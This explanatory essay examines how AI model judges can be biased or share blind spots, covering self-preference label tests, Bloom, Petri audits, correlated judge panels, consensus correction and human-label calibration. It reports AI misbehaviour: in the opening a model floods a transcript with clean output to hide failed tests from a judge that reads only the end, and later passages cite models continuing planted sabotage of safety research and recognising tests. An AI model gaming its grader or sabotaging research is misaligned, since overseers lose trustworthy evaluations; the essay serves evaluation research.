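A candidate model can sometimes affect its score without behaving any better. In one case from internal use, a model judge that saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript kept sending Opus 4.8 back to work because some tests had failed. Opus 4.8 inspected the program that ran the judge and decided that the judge was wrong. It then stopped writing "failed" and generated enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the judge's view. Anthropic describes attempts to get past model graders as very rare. The weakness had little to do with the judge's model family, since any judge that reads only the end of a transcript can miss what came before.

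Tests written by a model create a separate problem because the candidate may recognise them as artificial. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 how likely transcripts were to be artificial, the model easily distinguished fully simulated audit conversations from real sessions. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects subtle clues in text written by language models. Opus 4.8 had more difficulty with audit conversations that continued real coding sessions. A candidate that identifies a conversation as a likely test might behave more carefully than usual, and even a perfect judge would then be scoring unrepresentative behaviour.

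### The label test

Anthropic tests its judges for self-preference by changing what they are told about a transcript's author. A smaller Claude-class model acts as an agent on invented tasks, and in some transcripts it does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The judge scores how safe the behaviour is on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributes the transcript to Claude in one condition and to a different developer's leading model in the other. The measured bias is the average difference between the two scores.

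The test has four variants, because the judge may or may not be told that it is itself Claude, and may or may not reason before scoring. Anthropic reported results for older judges in the Mythos Preview card, and Anthropic added Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the later one:

| Judge | Extra points for work labelled as Claude's |
| --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | A measurable bias, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
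| Sonnet 4.6 | A noticeable bias in three of the four variants |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 |
| Early version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1, not significantly different from zero |
| Opus 4.7 | A small but significant bias, up to 0.4 in one variant |
| Opus 4.8 | No measurable bias in any variant |

The test is a good measure of favouritism because each transcript appears under both labels, so a difference in quality cannot explain a difference in scores. A judge that takes its instructions to be about Claude could show favouritism, but the strongest recent judges show little.

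Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's scores for adherence to the constitution may inherit that model's biases, and that a candidate might score well because it reasons as its judge does. It cites the label test as evidence that this influence was not large. In that test, Opus 4.7, which did the scoring here, showed a bias of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. This is small, though larger than the zero measured for Opus 4.8, the candidate. The more serious problem is that the label test does not measure whether a judge gives higher scores to candidates that reason as it does.

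Suppose a transcript has true quality q, and the judge misjudges it by an amount m whoever wrote it. If the judge adds λ points when told that the author was Claude, the label test measures

(q + λ + m) − (q + m) = λ.

Comparing the same transcript under two labels cancels the misjudgment m, as intended. But a blind spot that the grader shares with the model it grades would be part of m, so this comparison can't detect it.

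Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes a colleague's old test results without mentioning it. Human reviewers give this 4 out of 10 for safety. The judge, which would have done the same thing, overlooks the deletion and gives it 9 under either label. The measured self-preference is zero, although the score is five points too high. Another model in the family that deletes files for the same reason will pass the assessment.

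The test also excludes self-recognition, because Anthropic chose a model other than the judges to write the transcripts so that no judge would grade its own work. Any preference for familiar wording will affect the scores under both labels and cancel out too. The medical rankings showed that judges can strongly favour their own answers without being told who wrote them, so a judge could pass the label test and still have a large bias in an ordinary assessment.

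None of this shows that Claude judges have a large shared blind spot. To find out, Anthropic could compare their scores with people's scores for real Claude transcripts and for other models' transcripts containing similar behaviour. If the judges were more lenient than people towards both, the problem would be general leniency, but if they were more lenient only towards Claude's, it would be family preference.

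### Why a developer uses its own models

The most obvious reason to use model judges is scale. Reading 300,000 training transcripts at ten minutes each would take a person 50,000 hours. Anthropic estimates that its whole assessment of Opus 4.8 drew on over a hundred hours of expert time, including manual inspection of hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Without model judges, most transcripts would go unread, and rare behaviour would be especially easy to miss.

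An outside judge is not always better than one from the candidate's own family. As in the training experiments, an accurate judge from the same family may do less harm than a less accurate one from another. Some of the audit's coding sessions also contain copies of Anthropic's internal code, which a company would have good reason not to send to a competitor's model. A developer can also change its own judge in ways an outsider usually cannot, for example by removing safeguards that might make it refuse to simulate a criminal.

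Disclosure also helps, because readers can only object to the choice of graders if they know which models were used. Anthropic named its graders, published the label test and included a caveat about inherited bias. These disclosures make the assessment easier to criticise but do not correct its scores.

Feedback from ordinary use also provided some check on the scores. Before release, staff and outside pilot users complained that Opus 4.8 could be overconfident and argumentative about facts, that it was mildly sycophantic, and that it sometimes deleted files when the need to do so was debatable. Anthropic notes that some of this feedback did not match its measurements, but did not think any of it seriously contradicted them. For instance, Opus 4.8 scored almost perfectly on the dedicated test of overconfidence, but that test asked about unfamiliar command-line tools, so it could have been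 accurate without covering what users had noticed. Complaints from people who chose to report them are weak evidence of how common a fault is, but they do not depend on a Claude judge recognising the fault.

### Checking judges against 40 human-labelled transcripts

A judge's model family matters less if the judge is accurate. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour, and compares its judge's scores with people's. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. One model then invents scenarios, plays the user and simulates any tools. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

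The researchers hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, then had various models score them. The rank correlation with the human scores, which is 1 when both sets of scores put everything in the same order, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently about very low and very high scores, which matter most when the result depends on a threshold.

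Gupta and colleagues labelled these transcripts after they finished adjusting the judge's instructions, which guards against circular analysis. But they based the adjustments on mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they say this probably helped those two models rank highest. The comparison therefore does not show that Claude models are naturally the best judges.

Forty transcripts is also a small sample, so the correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. With only three or four transcripts per behaviour, the check provides little evidence of how well the judge recognises any particular one, and the sample is too small to establish whether the judge treats Claude models more leniently than others.

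Rank correlation can also miss a systematic error. If a judge scored every transcript two points too low, the order and the correlation would stay the same, but a conversation that deserved an 8 would get a 6 and fall below the threshold. Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge's low, medium and high scores with people's, which can reveal this sort of error if it is large enough.

In a separate test of repeatability, judges scored the same transcripts five times. The Claude judges almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied much more, so the Claude judges had less random error.

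A more demanding test used planted behaviour, much as LIGO uses planted signals. Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude models to behave in ten unusual ways, hid those instructions from the judge, and compared the results with those from the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the instructed version.

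### Bloom's results on self-preferential bias

Gupta and colleagues also used Bloom to measure *self-preferential bias*, a model's tendency to knowingly favour itself when it is supposed to be neutral. In a typical scenario, the model has to choose the best of several abstracts for a research paper. The abstracts have no clear difference in quality, but the prompt attributes one of them to the model.

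Among the four Claude models in the main comparison, Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias, and the ranking matched one that Anthropic had obtained with an earlier test. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration the researchers tried, but the order of the other three changed considerably depending on how much reasoning the model running the evaluation did.

Opus 4.1 ran and judged these evaluations, and it was also one of the models being evaluated. This circularity does limited harm because it is usually plain from the transcript whether a model picked the option with its own name on it, so the judge has little room for leniency. There is more room for bias in designing fair options and interpreting ambiguous answers.

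Giving Sonnet 4 more time to reason reduced its bias. It did so because the model increasingly identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than by choosing the other options more evenly. Declining is appropriate when the judge can identify its own work, but it offers no protection when nothing is labelled. Anthropic's label test has the same limitation, because a judge might learn to ignore the author's name and still make the same mistakes as the author.

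### Outside testers and judges from other families

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains, lets outsiders run a smaller version of the behavioural audit. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute ran it on Opus 4.8 and other developers' models, with 346 scenarios for each model. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 acted as investigators, and both also judged the results, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each published score is the average of the three judges' scores. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 appeared to be the best-aligned publicly available model on nearly all of the six measures.

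Averaging scores from three developers' judges gives better evidence for comparing developers than an audit with only Claude judges. If Opus 4.7 overrated a Claude model by 0.9 points and the other two judges were accurate, the average would be only 0.3 points too high. If each judge favoured its own developer's models by the same amount, the preferences would cancel when comparing those three developers. A fourth developer, with no judge on the panel, would still be at a disadvantage. Averaging also does not remove mistakes that all three judges make. Publishing each judge's scores separately would help readers look for family preference, such as Claude models doing unusually well with the Claude judge.

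The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8. It used the model as a research agent in a simulated AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. Opus 4.8 never did so spontaneously. In another test, the institute inserted a history in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Opus 4.8 continued it in 1% of cases, compared with 0% for Opus 4.7 and 7% for Mythos Preview. The institute urged caution about these results because the scenarios were limited and artificial and the models could often tell they were being tested.

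The 7% figure also matters for how far the judges can be trusted, because Mythos Preview helped audit Opus 4.8 and reviewed the assessment. It is a reason to test a judge's conduct as well as its accuracy, especially if the judge might one day have a motive to protect a related model. However, continuing an artificial sabotage attempt does not show that Mythos Preview would falsify an audit.

Outside tests can reveal changes that a developer's overall score hides. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 later in 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes that, according to the same card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety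 research tasks. Simula considers this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model more favourably than the evidence warranted.

The two results can both be right. Suppose the rate of a harmful behaviour rises from 1% to 7% in scenarios that give the model an opportunity for it, but only 20 of an audit's 1,300 scenarios do. The rate across the whole audit then rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Averaging can hide the change even if every score is correct, though a lenient judge could also hide it. Readers therefore need the results for individual behaviours as well as the overall figure.

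Anthropic's November 2026 card covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. The card again includes an automated behavioural audit, a section on self-serving bias and tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mowshowitz's independent review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low.

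### Which verdicts a biased judge could change

Suppose a developer will release a new model only if its answers beat a competitor's in more than half of comparisons. Its true win rate is 47%, so it should fail. The developer uses a judge from the new model's family, with a lift of 6.7 percentage points, the average that Awuni and colleagues found for family preference. The measured win rate is then

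47% + 6.7% = 53.7%,

and the model passes. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.1 points either way, so even the bottom of the range, 50.6%, is above half. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to about one point and the wrong verdict looks more certain.

A shift of this size changes the decision only if the true win rate is between 43.3% and 50%. A model with a true rate of 30% would still fail at 36.7%, and one at 60% would pass even without the shift. The actual shift varies with the judge and the task, so developers can't correct their results by subtracting the illustrative 6.7 points.

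Close comparisons between developers are the safety verdicts most vulnerable to a grader's preference for its own model family. A modest preference could reverse a claim that one company's model is less sycophantic than another's, particularly since people disagree about where politeness ends and sycophancy begins. Comparisons between two Claude models are less vulnerable because much of the preference should cancel out.

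When a behaviour is rare, the verdict depends more on how many cases the judge misses than on how much it raises scores on average. Suppose a model seriously deceives users in 20 of 1,000 test conversations, and the developer will not release it if the measured rate is above 1%. An unrelated judge that detects 16 of the cases gives a rate of 1.6%, so the model fails. A judge from the same model family that rates some of the deceptions as reasonable detects only 8, which gives a rate of 0.8%, so the model passes. If the judge detects none of them, the measured rate is zero, however many conversations are tested.

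Family preference cannot affect a result that a computer program checks. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, by placing attacks in 129 simulated web environments. A program recorded whether each attack succeeded. No attack succeeded with safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off. With reasoning on, at least one attack succeeded in 3.9% of the environments, compared with 12.4% for Opus 4.7. This comparison has a different weakness, because professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and might have found more effective ones against Opus 4.8.

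Some safety verdicts rest partly on evidence that a judge's leniency would not affect. Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Opus 4.8 did not raise the risk from misalignment. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, and its alignment seemed similar to that of Opus 4.7. A blind spot shared by the judge and the model it grades could undermine the second reason but would affect the first much less, because people or programs can check the answers to many capability tests. As models become more capable, a developer can rely less on the first reason, so errors in judging alignment matter more.

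Repeated comparisons with the previous model could also hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new model behaves 0.2 points worse than the last on a ten-point scale, but each judge has drifted with its family and scores the two models equally. After five releases, behaviour is a full point worse, although no assessment has shown a change. Rescoring the older models with the newest judge would not reveal the decline if that judge scored the old and new behaviour equally. A fixed set of transcripts with human scores could reveal the judges' drift, as a caesium standard reveals drift in a group of clocks.

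## Independent checks on a model grader

Human scores on a fixed set of transcripts can show that a judge has drifted, but they are expensive. A cheaper check is to average the scores of several judges. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are *independent*, meaning that knowing one judge's error on an answer doesn't help you predict another's. If judges tend to overrate the same answers, their errors are correlated.

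### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose n judges score the same answer, and judge i gives it

xᵢ = q + B + eᵢ,

where q is the answer's quality, B is a bias that all the judges share, and eᵢ is an error that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Suppose also that each eᵢ has variance s² and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², with one term for each judge and one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

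s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/n but leaves r alone. Dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)r gives the number of independent judges who would do equally well:

| Judges | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.5 | Equivalent independent judges if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | s² | s² | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2s² | 0.6s² | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.01s² | 0.505s² | 1.98 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges are slightly worse than two independent ones.

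The bias B does not appear in the variance. If every judge scores a point too high, so does the average, whether there are five judges or a hundred. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators with similar training whose biases correlate at 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would. Their chance variation is independent, though, so averaging cuts it to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel's steadier scores can therefore be misleading, because they are almost as biased as one member's.

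Disagreement among the judges does not reveal what they share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if the judges have the same average bias, the expected squared distance between their scores and the panel's average is

s²(1 − r)(n − 1)/n.

As r rises, the judges disagree less and their average gets worse. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can identify a shared error from the scores alone, just as comparing the five clocks could not reveal their shared drift. Identifying a shared error requires an outside reference or a further assumption.

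### Panels from several families

Developers often choose judges from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth

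9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. Their majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

The best single judge scored 71.8% on this task, and on two similar tasks the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires reference answers. Some of the sentences were also ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict could be a reasonable minority reading. But ambiguity does not explain everything, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

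Using judges from different companies did not reduce the correlation between them much. The average was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most closely correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little better than a simple majority.

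*SynthAVE* (2026) uses a panel of models to check product labels for online shops. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every member. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. By contrast, *SLMJury* (2026) reports that its best three-judge panel of small models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for its best single judge.

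A lower correlation may also matter less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, look at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, this happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, so here a modest gain in accuracy helps more than switching model families.

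Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, pairs from different families had a slightly higher rate of shared false acceptances than pairs from the same family.

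Panels work better against family preference, a judge's bias toward models from its own family, because judges from other families do not share it. Koyama and colleagues combined several image-caption judges using fitted weights. The combination showed less preference for particular models and judged at least as well. The choice of judges still matters. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of comparisons had a different winner when one judge on the panel was related to one of the two candidates than when the panel was balanced across families.

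### Looking for contradictions

Logic can supply the further assumption that Afrin and Shihab's proof requires. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which we can know without checking which number is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

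Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim, so the contradictions prove they share at least six errors. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks like a correct answer. In the experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers both accepted were false, and contradictions proved, without any labels, that at least 11% were. Training a judge to be consistent would remove the contradictions but not necessarily the errors.

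In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to comparisons by giving a judge two identical answers, so any verdict other than a tie must be an error. The name comes from light detectors, which produce a small current even in the dark. The test can show that a judge has preferences with no basis in the answers, but it can't detect self-preference, because both answers have the same author and the same mistakes.

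### Pulling judges towards their average

*Consensus correction* treats the judges' average as a substitute for the truth and adjusts each judge towards it. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to ten models that compared pairs of one another's answers. The results updated Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise after a win and fall after a loss. A small neural network adjusted how far each comparison moved the ratings and softened the judge's verdict. Its inputs included how closely each answer resembled the judge's own, a possible sign of self-preference. Zhang and colleagues trained the network, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten.

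They then tested it on 100 new prompts for which they had human preferences. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above.

The plain average of the ten judges' scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the corrected judges achieved. Someone who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their scores. The correction is more useful for someone who wants to run a single judge after training.

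It works because many of the judges' biases pointed in different directions. If one judge scores an answer two points too high and another scores it two points too low, moving each halfway to their average halves both errors. Now suppose an answer deserves 5, and three of four judges share a habit that makes them give it 7:

| | Three biased judges | Accurate judge | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
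| Before correction | 7 | 5 | 6.5 |
| After moving halfway to the average | 6.75 | 5.75 | 6.5 |

The judges now disagree half as much, but the average is as wrong as before and the accurate judge has become less accurate. If the correction continues, all four will give 6.5, and no one will be able to tell from their scores that one of them used to be right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias most of the judges share.

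They also found that judges can agree more closely with one another while matching human ratings less well. When they removed the inputs about the judge's own answer and retrained the network, the judges agreed even more closely than under the full method, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. Without the human ratings, this version would have looked better than the full method.

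### People as the reference

Human labels are the usual way to avoid checking models only against other models, but human judgments are noisy too. Awuni and colleagues asked three researchers with graduate-level training to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one annotator, who left no notes, gave nearly every verdict high confidence and agreed poorly with both of the others. Excluding someone partly for disagreeing tends to raise the measured agreement, although Awuni and colleagues had fixed the exclusion criteria in advance.

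The remaining two annotators agreed on 266 of the 400 pairs, or 66.5%. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement in the same way as error consistency, was 0.48, which implies they would have agreed on about 35% of pairs by chance. The model panel gave the same verdict as the annotators on 57.1% of the pairs where they agreed, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them on 42.1%. These labels don't measure how good the panel was on the other 134 pairs, which were probably the hardest.

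A noisy reference can also make judges look as if they share an error. If a person underrates an answer by two points, every accurate judge appears to overrate it by two points when compared with that person. Afrin and Shihab suggest calculating the judges' errors twice, each time against a different reference. If the two references' errors are unrelated, their noise drops out of the estimated correlation on average. They recommend references of different kinds, such as an exact checking program and a separate judge, because two related models could make the same mistakes.

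Adding annotators reduces noise but does not ensure that they are rating the right thing. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The raters agreed well with one another and with model judges that were asked about satisfaction. Yet 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying had failed to do what the customer wanted. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so the satisfaction ratings gave almost no information about success.

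A developer who had validated a satisfaction judge against these people would have approved the judge. Better evidence helped. When Bodhwani and colleagues showed a judge the customer's task and the agent's actions, and instructed it to consider whether the problem was solved, 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations it saw.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

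People cannot label everything, but a small labelled sample can correct the average of a large judged one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways to do this. In *prediction-powered inference*, the corrected estimate is

judge's average on the large set − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled set.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. People label another 400 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and the judge marks these too:

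| | People accept | People reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge accepts | 238 | 50 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 102 |

The judge accepts 288 of the 400 answers and people accept 248, so the judge's acceptance rate is too high by 40/400, or 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the large set is 70% − 10% = 60%. The human labels alone would have given 62%, because the 400 answers happened to be slightly better than average. The judge's 72% acceptance rate on them also suggests this.

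The variance of the corrected estimate is the sum of one part from each set. The large set contributes 0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000, or 0.00002. In the labelled set, the judge and people differ on 60 of 400 answers, so the variance of the difference is 0.15 − 0.1² = 0.14, and dividing by 400 gives 0.00035. The resulting margin of error is about 3.8 points either way, compared with 4.8 points for the 400 human labels alone. Matching that margin without the judge would take about 635 human labels. With only 40 labels, the number of transcripts in Bloom's hand-labelled check, the corrected estimate would have a margin of almost 12 points.

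The judge's 10,000 verdicts save some human work, but less than one might expect from their number. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. With very few labels, the correction can do worse than using the human labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore requires at least 15 labelled items before its software will report statistics from a judge.

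The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of those the developer wants to know about. If people label only the answers that a judge flagged, or answers from last year's model, the correction may be wrong. This mistake is especially easy to make when a judge favours its own answers. Suppose the judge's acceptance rate is 14 points too high for its own answers and 6 points too high for a competitor's, and the labelled sample contains equal numbers of both. Subtracting the average error of 10 points from both scores leaves the judge's own model 4 points too high and the competitor 4 points too low, so the unfair advantage is still 8 points. To remove it, people have to label a random sample from each model and correct each model's score separately.

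The method also treats human labels as the truth. If people approve of polite conversations that solve nothing, the correction will move the judge's average towards theirs. The labels must therefore still be valid, and measuring the judge's consistency does not remove this requirement. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), common reliability statistics depend partly on how much the scored answers vary in quality, so the same judge can look more or less reliable on a different set of answers.

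### Tasks that a program can check

A program that checks answers avoids both the noise in human judgments and a model judge's preferences. He, Liu and Chen built one that compares claims in research papers with the papers' own tables (*From Prose to Properties*, 2026). They planted 553 faults in the tables. The program found all of them and raised no false alarms on 19 correct tables. Given the same evidence, one model judge found 342 of the faults, and another, which also had a calculator, found 319. The program also found two errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed.

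Before the program can check a claim, someone has to turn the claim into a precise condition, and He, Liu and Chen could do this and connect the condition to reported evidence for only 54 of 243 claims. The program then reached a verdict on 40 of those. These verdicts show only whether a sentence matches a table, not whether the experiment was sound.

Checkable tasks can also show where a judge stops being useful. Bodhwani and colleagues compared a judge's ranking of 25 agents with a ranking by task success rate, measured mostly by fixed checks on the outcome. The two rankings matched closely, with a correlation of 0.94. The judge preferred the worse of two agents less than 1% of the time when their success rates differed widely, but 31% of the time when they differed by less than ten percentage points. Success rates are usually this close when developers choose between two versions of a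 good model.

A model grader's accuracy on tasks that a program can check is weaker evidence of its accuracy on other tasks. A grader that marks algebra accurately may still overrate advice that sounds like its own, and a program cannot check whether a reply to a grieving user was kind.

### Planting errors

To test a judge on answers that no program can mark, a developer can damage a good answer in a known way and see whether the score falls. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) reports an early test of this kind, in which a judge with a plain prompt lowered its score for 20 of 49 answers with planted sequence errors. When the prompt included a rubric, the judge lowered its score for none of them. The models tested are now old, but the result shows that changing a judge's instructions can create a blind spot that the developer would miss without such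 a test.

Developers can also vary the amount of damage. In *Noise-Response Calibration*, Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the inputs that models were classifying, expecting accuracy to fall as the noise increased. Accuracy fell for text but showed no significant decline for most of the tables of data. It also tended to be lower on the datasets where noise made no difference. One possible explanation is that the models were making little use of the numbers even before noise was added.

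Bodhwani and colleagues damaged a customer-service agent by changing settings such as how many steps it could take. Its success rate fell from 66% for the best versions to 5% for the worst, but satisfaction ratings barely changed. Among the damaged versions, the one with conversations cut off partway through received the highest human rating. Scores from the judge that could see the task fell, but less than the success rate did.

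Planting errors to test a grader works only if the errors are really there. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote false answers for judges to reject. A setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts also applied to one of the models writing answers, and cut its Turkish answers to a few words. One judge then appeared to be 32 points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The gap persisted when Ballı went from 50 items to 500, because every new item had the same fault. It disappeared when he corrected the setting. He found the fault only by reading the answers.

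Errors made by a fixed rule are easier to verify. Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 sentences, and made it skip 20 of them without reporting it. Comparing each sentence with its original immediately identified all 20. This method suits small, definite errors such as a wrong figure or a missing step. It is much harder to write a rule that makes advice 10% less wise, or to check that it worked.

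Planted errors also depend on what someone thought could go wrong. To test for the ethanol mistake, a developer would already have to know about it. A judge that catches 90 of 100 planted errors may still miss most of the mistakes it would make itself, because those are the ones it rates as plausible.

### Counterparts in physical calibration

A panel of model judges resembles a set of thermometers filled with different substances. Regnault could compare mercury in several kinds of glass because he knew which part of the instrument he had changed. Developers who choose judges from different companies usually know little about the models' training data, and two companies may have trained on the same inaccurate web page. Developers need reference answers to measure how strongly the judges' errors correlate.

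Consensus correction works like the rule that gives more weight to clocks that match the average, but timekeepers can also check that average against a caesium standard. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable independent check when they trained their network, and they used human preferences only to test it.

Checking a model judge for contradictions resembles Regnault's test of comparability. Both can prove that something is wrong without knowing the true value, but both miss consistent errors. Unlike an air thermometer, however, a judge can be trained to pass its test.

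Human labels serve as measurement standards for a model grader, but they are less consistent than physical standards. Two good triple-point cells agree to within a thousandth of a degree, while two trained annotators agreed on two-thirds of pairs. The cell also has an agreed value on the temperature scale, but people have not agreed on what makes one answer better than another, so two annotators may disagree without either being wrong.

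Using a labelled sample to correct a judge's average leaves each of the 10,000 verdicts unchanged, so a developer can't use the correction to choose which answers to train on or to find a dangerous reply the judge missed. In contrast, subtracting one degree from the slipped thermometer's readings corrects every reading.

Tasks with checkable answers resemble the fixed points used to calibrate a thermometer. A bath with a temperature between two fixed points lies on the same scale as they do, but algebra and condolence letters share no such scale, so a grader's accuracy on one gives no rule for estimating its accuracy on the other.

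Planted errors are surrogate signals, like the pushes on LIGO's mirrors. But nobody has a theory of judges, like the physicists' theory of their detector, that relates how a judge responds to planted errors to how it responds to natural ones. A developer can make planted errors more like natural ones by using mistakes that models in the judge's own family have made, once people or an answer key has identified some.
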